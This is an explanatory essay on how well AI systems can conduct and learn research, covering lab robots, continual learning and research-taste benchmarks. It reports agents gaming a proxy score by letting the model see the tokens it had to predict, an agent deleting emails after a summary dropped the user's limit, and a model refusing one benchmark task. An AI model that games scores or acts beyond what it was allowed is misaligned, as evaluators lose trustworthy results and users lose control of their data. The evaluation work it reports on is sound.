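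In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström used Eve, the robotic platform in the Chalmers system, to test computer predictions about a little-understood yeast gene, then proposed a role for the gene based on the measurements. *Will self driving robot labs replace biologists* describes a system in which a language model acts as the scientist and robots do simple laboratory tasks. The system works on making proteins in a test tube, without living cells. Meagan Olsen, a PhD student, had previously tested 1,231 mixtures for this purpose in more than 40 experiments over four months, and found a recipe at least six times cheaper than existing ones.

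Physical experiments are also noisier than software. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists unnoticed faults, gradual drift, contamination, mixed-up samples and unclear protocols. If the yeast dies, the idea may have been wrong, or a robot may have used the wrong bottle. An agent that can't tell which happened will learn the wrong lesson. Finding out takes patience like Checkhov's, which is the sort of know-how the agent would be trying to acquire. It could learn that patience, but the extra checks would use up experimental rounds.

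### Two hundred rounds of trial and error

How long each experiment takes to run can matter more than how fast the learner thinks. Suppose a skill takes 200 experiments to learn, and each has to wait for the result of the last. Suppose also that an AI system needs ten minutes to study a result and set up the next experiment, while a person needs a day.

| Length of one experiment | Total time for the AI system | Total time for the person |
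|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 2.8 days | 201 days |
| One day | 201 days | 400 days |
| One month | 16 years 8 months | 17 years 3 months |

The AI system finishes about 70 times sooner when each experiment takes ten minutes, but it saves only seven months out of seventeen years when each takes a month. The small training runs in Si and colleagues' study are like the shortest experiments; they were allowed 25 minutes each on the speed problem. Growing the Chalmers yeast took most of a day. SmolLM3's training run took nearly a month, so some rounds of AI research are as slow as those in many physical laboratories, even though all the equipment is software.

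Running many experiments at once makes each round more informative, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a result. Better judgement saves time by reducing the number of rounds. A system that needed only 100 rounds would save little more than a day in the top row of the table and over eight years in the bottom one. Good judgement is most valuable where experiments are slow, but that is also where a system would get the least practice, as nuclear weapons designers do.

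### When the score is a poor stand-in

Slow experiments can be sped up by measuring something that gives results sooner. A developer can train a small model instead of a large one, or a biologist can watch cells for a day instead of patients for a year. The AI agent then learns whatever improves the faster measure, whether or not it helps with the real goal.

Sometimes the agent finds a way to cheat. While Si and colleagues were developing their speed problem, several of the proposed changes let the language model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, which lowered its loss without making it better at predicting text. The researchers fixed this by making the final test reveal the text one token at a time and by preventing changes to the test's settings. In Scientist World, Lu and colleagues hid half of each evaluation from the agents and banned changes that would turn the task into a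 different problem.

Hidden tests catch an agent that has fitted its method to the visible ones. They don't help if the score measures the wrong thing, because the hidden tests use the same score. They also can't separate judgement from luck in a single attempt. Bansal and Balaji (2026) argue in *OpenDiscoveryTrace* that evaluators should therefore examine how an AI system reached its result as well as the result. Lu and colleagues deal with luck by averaging over many problems, because a good idea can fail in one setting and a mediocre one can happen to work.

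Scale is a harder problem for AI research. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas also help larger models. An agent that learned from thousands of small runs might become very good at choosing changes that help only small models. Small runs can also miss faults in the large-scale set-up, as the SmolLM3 team's small runs missed the seed bug.

Developers can periodically check a quick measure against the real goal and correct it where the two differ. For AI research, this means training large models to see which small-scale lessons still hold, and each run can take weeks.

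## Can an AI learn on the job, as a new colleague does?

Someone who joins a research group can learn from colleagues instead of discovering everything by experiment. They can ask why a script has an odd setting, watch a colleague track down a fault, and hand in a first attempt for others to correct. The Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov in much this way, and they kept the skill after he went home.

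An AI system can also ask questions, study a record of someone's work and redo a draft after criticism. It has more trouble keeping what it learns, because its weights normally don't change while people use it. Developers can make lessons last in several ways, but each loses something.

| Method | What the system keeps | For how long | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Everything in the context window | Until the session ends or the window fills up | All of it, unless something saves it |
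| Saved notes and skill files | Whatever the model wrote down | Until someone changes or deletes the files | Anything the model didn't notice or couldn't put into words |
| Retrieval | Full records of past work | As long as the store exists | Records that the search fails to find |
| Periodic fine-tuning | Patterns across many examples | Until later training overwrites them | Details of single cases, and anything since the last round |
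| Weight updates during use | Patterns from recent work | Until later updates overwrite them | Older skills, if the updates disturb them |

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, and an agent loads the file when needed. Retrieval means searching a store of past records and copying the most relevant ones into the context window.

Models can learn a good deal within a session. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel describes writing an essay with a model one passage at a time. Its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so Patel rewrote them and showed it the results. It then began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned about Patel's style when the session ended.

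Developers can combine the methods. In Weber and Taneja's design, a professional's stored corrections take effect within hours, and people can easily undo a bad one. The developer uses the corrections to update the weights only after enough have accumulated. Weber and Taneja warn that corrections may become rarer because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, which would look the same as the system improving.

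### The case that notes are not enough

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), starts from a small experiment. Lee gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished 2012 essay about a maple syrup theft, and it suggested other writers as possible authors. After four more paragraphs it named Lee with some confidence, but it couldn't point to any phrase or habit that identified him.

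Lee concludes that language models, like people, have implicit knowledge that they can't explain. But a model gains this knowledge only in training, whereas people gain it all day. ChatGPT could recognise Lee because its training data included plenty of Lee's published work. According to Lee, a model is much worse at learning the style of a writer it first encounters in its context window.

As scientists run experiments, they look for patterns in the data and form hunches they often can't explain. Lee argues that an AI scientist built from today's models has no reliable or scalable way to find patterns and form such hunches from data it encounters after deployment.

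Agents that save files seem to offer a way around the problem. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that an agent is "just its files", so its owner can replace the language model and still have the same agent. Lee sees this as a weakness, because if only the files last, the agent can keep only what a model can write down. Lee compares such an agent to a company that hires a different temporary worker each week. Each worker arrives with general training, reads the notes and spends several hours adding to them before leaving. Even with excellent notes, the next worker won't have the hunches that the last one had started to form.

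An AI may lose information even within a single session. Lee says that leading models' context windows have been stuck at around a million tokens for a couple of years, and that developers try to use much less because long contexts are expensive and models handle them less well. When a session gets too long, many systems replace the older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Lee describes a woman who asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. Compaction dropped the second part of the request, and the agent started deleting emails. In an example closer to research, Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement the two had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

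Patel thinks that better notes would not be enough, because at some point the experience has to build up in one brain. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each has one session, writes notes for the next and leaves. However long the line, no set of notes would let a student play well on the first try.

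The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing depends on breath and fingers, and so is largely what Collins calls somatic knowledge. In chick sexing, a page of instructions helped novices a great deal, but learning the rare types still took years of examples. Research judgement could be similar, with notes quickly teaching the common cases but not the unusual ones.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that nobody will build a training programme for each such task, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of other small tasks like this one. A new employee picks them all up from a few comments and some practice.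 So even if a model can learn any one of these tasks, it may still be impractical for the whole job.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that during training, models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. AI companies spend 30% to 50% of their computing on serving users, and Patel calls it a waste that this experience does so little to improve the models. Patel also gives the best counterargument. People often say a new employee takes six months to become useful, and if a context window could hold those six months, the model might not need to change its weights at all. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for long contexts combined with good summaries and detailed documentation. Patel doubts that keeping experience in context would work for long, because the context would keep growing and people seem to generalise partly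 by compressing what they have experienced.

No one has tested Lee's argument directly. Lee says in the comments at Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, that the obvious experiment would be to teach a model to recognise writers who are not in its training data, but that this would require a large collection of unpublished articles.

### Learning new rules with fixed weights

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn something new in use, with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times. It sees the result of every action and a final score, and it can carry lessons into the next round, but its weights stay the same. In half the games, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds, but the underlying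 rule doesn't.

The table gives some of the results, on a common scale for all games. Improvement is the average score in the last two or three rounds minus the average in the first two or three.

| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
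| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

The leading models improved about as much as the best people and had higher average scores. A human reached the highest peak score, but Li and colleagues chose the top humans by peak score, which favours them on that measure. People tried more varied strategies and repeated themselves less. Agents often settled for a strategy that partly worked. Some learned a rule but couldn't plan with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

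Li and colleagues also compared ways of carrying lessons forward. With the model Kimi K3, an agent that forgot everything between rounds improved by 0.3 points. One that wrote itself short lessons after each round improved by 14.8, and one that kept the full record of earlier rounds improved by 16.9. An agent that writes lessons can turn a wrong guess into a rule. In a game about making gems, after one combination of ingredients failed, the agent's new instructions ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record can recheck what happened and revise its conclusion.

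With Claude Opus 5, some methods that wrote lessons did slightly better than those that kept full records. Both models did best in OpenCode, a program that gives an agent files and tools and lets it decide when to look back at earlier results or do a calculation. Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points there, compared with at most 12.3 with the other methods.

These results count against a strong version of Lee's claim, since the agents learned rules that their training could not have taught them. But the rules in these games are short and easy to state once found, so they are not much like the knowledge Lee has in mind, such as a sense that a loss curve looks wrong. The agents also had at most ten rounds, while a colleague learns over months.

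Results in more ordinary tasks are mixed. *Memory Tax* (2026) gave a small model several kinds of memory of past tasks. On website tasks, condensing long records into strategies could work better than retrieving the most similar past tasks in full. On tasks that involved calling software tools, several of the more elaborate memories did worse than plain retrieval. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons stored by one model also helped a different model, which supports Andreessen's view that an agent's files can outlast its model. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents can't reliably improve from experience over long periods. They repeat mistakes and have trouble with conflicting or outdated information.

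### Moving experience into the weights

If Lee and Patel are right, lasting skill requires changes to the model's weights. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes the model worse at things it could already do. Developers can avoid this by making very small updates, but then the model learns little.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use in-context learning to produce gentler updates. They run the same model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a question along with an expert's answer to it, and the "student" sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. For a question x, an expert demonstration c and a student's answer y, the basic method reduces the average of

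log [P(y | x) ÷ P(y | x, c)].

Suppose the model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without the demonstration and 5% with it. The term is then log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes that answer less likely. In practice, a variant that swaps the two distributions worked better. Because the student trains on its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes, a little like a new colleague whose drafts come back with comments.

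The method depends on the model doing much better when it sees a demonstration. In a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion weights got 42% right alone and 100% with demonstrations. The perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration answered the question being asked. But Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. They then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, while a model trained to imitate the expert answers directly began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next.

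A related method did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, but fell back to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end. A version whose teacher changed more quickly collapsed almost to zero.

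Ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers instead of correcting every word, taught the model more slowly but left it above its starting level in every area. Wang and colleagues think that word-by-word correction also teaches the model the teacher's noise and formatting quirks. The damage from this correction was often worst in subjects fairly close to the one the model was learning. If this holds for research know-how, a model that picks up one laboratory's habits could get worse at the slightly different methods of another.

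A colleague also has to keep learning from new experience. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, repeated a cycle in which an agent searches the web to answer questions, a model writes down lessons from the attempts, and training moves those lessons into the agent's weights. The first round improved performance, but with existing methods it fell in later rounds, in some cases below its starting level.

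When lessons described particular attempts, 94% of them contained names or other details specific to one question, and the gains soon disappeared. Gains from general principles lasted longer. When the teacher was given all the lessons throughout a task, the agent answered prematurely 64% of the time by the third round, sometimes without searching at all. It never answered prematurely when the teacher was given only the lessons relevant to each step. Training the student on complete examples produced by a teacher that had the lessons was more stable than having the teacher correct the student's attempts, which is the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues' work would suggest.

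Chen and colleagues' preference for general principles also seems to conflict with the success of full records in the games. A likely explanation is that a model can reread a record and interpret it differently, but once training has turned an incidental detail into a habit, the model has no record to reread. It might therefore be best for a system to keep its raw records and train only on lessons that have held up.

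These experiments show that models can gain lasting skills from experience, but they don't yet show that models can keep doing so month after month. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on fairly small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and much larger models may behave differently.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the job as easily and quickly as a person. Six months later Patel expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 and human-level versions perhaps five to ten years off. In a comment on the June essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people mostly learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt,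 but Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He expects AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency with far more data and computing, and so to automate their research fully before AI matches the best people at learning on the job.

### Agreements that nobody wrote down

Memory doesn't help if the system never comes across the lesson. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that failed because they didn't know the unwritten agreements between parts of a project's software.

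One agent had to write a function that sets up a system for answering questions from a collection of documents. Code elsewhere in the project put every question into a standard template before converting it into numbers for the search, and the documents needed the same template to match the questions properly. The function also had to register its language model in a shared directory, because other components would use a default model without warning if they didn't find it there. Nothing in the project stated either requirement. The agent's code followed the visible instructions and ran without an error, but it failed every test.

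Jiang and colleagues found no sign in the agent's recorded reasoning that it suspected a gap, and the agent never looked for either agreement. An agent in this position won't ask a colleague or search its notes, because it has no reason to think of the question. Human newcomers have the same problem, which Collins calls mismatched salience. They overcome it partly because someone who knows the project sees their work and objects.

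PRAXIS, a system built by Jiang and colleagues, has an agent learn by practising instead of from a colleague. It hides the code of an existing function, asks the agent to rewrite it from a description, and runs both versions on the same inputs. If the results differ, the agent can revise its version up to three times. If it still fails, PRAXIS shows it the original. The agent then writes a note on what it had missed, including the evidence and when the note applies. PRAXIS attaches the note to the relevant code and to other code that depends on it. When an agent later opens any of that code for a new task, the note appears automatically.

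Jiang and colleagues tested this on new functions in 25 real projects. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, a standard agent solved 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of everything the new function relied on raised its success rate by only about a fifth. With the notes from PRAXIS, it solved 32.1%, compared with 27.5% for the best competing system. The benefit depended heavily on the model. The notes raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.0% to 42.8%, but Qwen3.6-Plus's only from 26.0% to 27.5%. They also raised the share of bugs that agents fixed in scientific software from 27.2% to 31.2%.

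Some of this knowledge was less hidden than Jiang and colleagues suggest. When they skipped the practice and had the notes drawn directly from the source code, the agent still solved 27.5%, keeping about two-thirds of the gain. A careful reader of the code could therefore have supplied much of the know-how by organising it well and delivering it at the right moment. Two engineers who checked a sample of the notes found mostly project rules, ways of using particular components, and assumptions about inputs and outputs. Collins would call nearly all of this knowledge relational, since people could have written it down but hadn't.

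PRAXIS also had working code to compare its attempts with. A research group can provide a similar reference for its established software and procedures, but not for an experiment that nobody has done. In that case, the agent would still need a person to spot what it had missed.

### How much is local knowledge worth?

Local knowledge raised the share of tasks GPT-5.5 solved from about one in six to more than two in five. The model still failed most tasks, so missing agreements were only part of the difficulty.

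An earlier trial studied people who already had this kind of knowledge. The research institute METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for tasks that experienced open-source developers did on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, according to the abstract that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Part of the reason may be that the tools lacked the developers' knowledge of their projects' conventions. But the figure combines every effect of using the tools, including time spent on instructions and checking, so it doesn't isolate the value of local knowledge. The data are from February to June 2025, and the tools have improved greatly since.

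METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 but later judged its results unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small (METR, 2026). An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

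## How good are AI systems' research skills now?

On short AI research problems with a clear score, the best model now gets more out of each hour of computing than experienced human researchers. Models look weaker when they have to choose the problem themselves, but that skill is harder to score. Some tests compare models' judgments with measured results, while others compare them with researchers' decisions or experts' preferences, which a good idea may not match.

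### A test of experimental taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated experimental taste from coding skill by giving research decisions and coding to different models. The model under test, the researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next. The coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it is instructed not to make research decisions or suggest experiments. Another model rejects any description so vague that the coder would have to fill in something important.

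There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, pretraining, fine-tuning and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that nobody can train a model on the answers, but they published one unused task. In it, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens of uncleaned web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small model on. The score is the model's average loss on good-quality text. Every language counts equally, although there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

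A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. Once the researcher sees the loss for each language, it might filter out spam, change the shares or adjust the training settings. Each choice uses some of the budget of 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI processor. The experiments run one at a time. The researcher can see each solution's score on one dataset, but the final result depends on another dataset whose scores stay hidden.

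For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same coder and budget as the models, and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt, which is harder for a model to beat than a typical expert's.

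### How the compute multiplier works

The main result is a compute multiplier, which measures how much less experimental computing a model needs than the expert. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower final score and compare how long each attempt took to reach it. The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget.

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach the lower final score ÷ model's hours to reach it

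Suppose a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model had instead finished at 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.8 after 10 hours, the multiplier would have been 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which ignores time and compares the final scores. In the first case it is 1.5.

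Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the compute multipliers, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. The comparison works poorly for models far from the experts' level. For example, a model that passes the expert's final score gets no credit for any further improvement. They therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the experts' scale. The figures for the newest models depend partly on this conversion.

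| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
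| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above the experts' level. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its figures come from the other seven. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously from one to another. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

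The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The performance multiplier shows no such acceleration. It doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (interval 8.4 to 29.8 months). Forecasts of automated AI research are sensitive to how fast the compute multiplier doubles.

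The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 hours raising the score from 0.95 to 1, a model that is only slightly better might reach 1 in half the time and get a compute multiplier of 2 for a small improvement in the result. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 means it saved more than half the experts' computing time, but its final scores were only about 14% higher.

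The models were also much cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. A company could spend the difference on more attempts or more thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its compute multiplier seemed to rise by about 38%, though the interval includes no improvement. The model also began writing down numerical predictions before each experiment and listing the results that would make it stop early.

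### Noise and missing scores

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when only the random seed changed, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. If runs that differ only in their seed vary by 0.02 and a new idea raises the score by 0.01, an expert would treat the idea as unproven, but Fable might build its next five experiments on it.

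The Glasgow physicists learned much the same caution from Checkhov. Fable could do well without it partly because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen tasks whose scores had little noise. Working without that caution would probably do more harm in a yeast laboratory.

Researchers also often have to work out how to measure progress. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which they told the model that there was a hidden score but not how they calculated it. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who didn't have it.

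Without the official score, both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have had better judgement about what to measure, even though losing the official score hurt both models about equally.

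Experimental taste also includes predicting what an experiment will show, because a researcher who already knows the answer can skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608, relative to the usual score change in that attempt. Random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continued, they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

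### Taste or optimisation?

One can object that TasteVal measures optimisation, the search for whatever raises a given score, and that taste includes knowing when to try something entirely different. Jaffe and Sherburn provide much of the evidence for this objection themselves. They had a model sort 540 final solutions, from 18 models, into four classes:

- tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings
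- composed: a new combination of known parts
- modified: a known part with a change to its structure
- invented: at least one part that did not exist in the literature

None of the solutions was a new invention, and neither was any of about 1,600 other experiments, some of them failures, from the most successful attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that progress on their test has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

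However, the experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so a lack of invention does not distinguish the models from the people they competed with. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for a new method to show an advantage, and much of ordinary research consists of choosing which known parts to combine. The objection is more a limit on what the test covers than a reason to dismiss the result. The test does not show whether models could match the best researchers at finding the occasional idea that changes a field.

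Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes longer projects, in which 936 AI agents each led a study over a 12-week period. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers.

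The advantage in rigour is doubtful, because the same project found that reviewers who read only the text missed errors in the code. The gap in new concepts is large, but it may reflect what agents do when nobody pushes them to be original, which tended to be making small variations on existing tests. In mathematics, where answers are easy to check, models have found ideas that experts had missed.

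### Doing what researchers did next

Outside AI research, experiments often take too long to run as part of a test. Evaluators can instead ask a model to make a past decision without showing it what happened next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) does this with 20 decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and has to commit to the next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

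GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with intervals of about seven or eight points either way. The next best model, Grok 4.7, met 29.6%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped enough for Reilly and colleagues to conclude that the models already had the knowledge they needed but often failed to use it when it was relevant.

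The laboratory's decision is a reasonable standard, since the people who made it had access to the materials and had to deal with the consequences. But, as in the ResearchTrails tests, a model can lose marks for making a better choice than people did.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to whole research communities. The researchers gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from January to August 2026.

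A language model summarised each proposal and paper in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each human paper, the system found the five most similar proposals and checked whether any of them agreed with the paper on each part. Rarer agreement counts for more: each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that agree with another human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers shared a problem with another paper and 4.0% shared an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach.

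Human papers score only 10.5% to 13.9% for agreement with one another on this measure, depending on the field. The models' proposals reached about 18% of that human level on average. They did somewhat better, at 26%, when Zhong and colleagues compared which earlier papers the proposals cited. The proposals often addressed a problem that people were working on, but rarely used the same approach.

For example, some models lose time fetching some of their components from slower memory. One human-written paper addressed this by retraining the part of the model that chooses which components to use, so that it would reuse recent ones. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which components it would need, so that the computer could fetch them early. This counted as a different approach, but the comparison did not show that it was worse.

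The most serious problem for IdeaTaste is that the model that matched the most human ideas, the 2025 model Llama 4 Scout, wrote the proposals that expert reviewers rated lowest, with an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer human ideas than most of the other models but had the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. If matching were a good measure of taste, models that matched more human ideas should generally have received higher ratings.

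Eleven reviewers gave these ratings to 192 proposals and papers without being told which came from AI and which from people. The biggest gap was in expected success, where the AI proposals averaged 50 and the human papers 71. That gap was 15 points for AI proposals that matched a human paper and 26 for those that matched none. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are mostly weaker directions, not opportunities people had overlooked.

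That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours the papers, which report completed research that somebody thought worth publishing, whereas nobody had tried the proposals. The reviewers also recognized 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected the marks they gave. The six models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence of what the leading models can do.

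### Better designs, but better questions?

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) wondered whether TasteVal's results would hold outside "the much cleaner field of AI R&D". They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave each model 15 attempts and summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who supervised Hall's PhD.

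Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others PhD candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would teach them more about something important. Hall and Myers call the test SnyderBench.

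GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Its proposals often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states may differ in many other ways. From January 2026, nearly all new leading models did better than Snyder on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule separates otherwise similar groups. GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

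The importance of the models' questions improved much less. In the same report, no OpenAI model won more than half of the comparisons on importance, and only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder.

The result on design has two caveats. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could use methods that became common only after he wrote them. The graders also judged the designs from written descriptions, and a natural experiment that looks convincing in a summary can prove unworkable when someone obtains the data.

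A deeper problem with the result on questions is that the human graders, as Hall and Myers found, did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so a model could not reliably match their standard. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person chose it, in which case a model could not win by choosing good questions. A simpler possibility is that PhD candidates have not yet learned to judge importance, or that a short summary gives them too little information.

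SnyderBench and IdeaTaste seem to give opposite results. In SnyderBench, models did well on design and poorly on questions. In IdeaTaste, models found the research problems humans had chosen more easily than the humans' approaches. The results differ partly because the tests used different models and fields. The tests also applied different standards, and a design can be more convincing than a published one because it differs from it. The two results therefore don't show that models are generally better at either questions or design.

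### When experts set the standard

Disagreement between experts was also the main obstacle for Baig, Joren and Benton (2026). *TASTE*, their study with the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a field where a project's value is hard to measure even after it is finished. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

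Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences predicted another's only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strong preferences stated after the discussions. Some of the earlier disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work.

The final test used only the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers would agree with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. A model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so Fable was barely above chance and the other models were not clearly above it.

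Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

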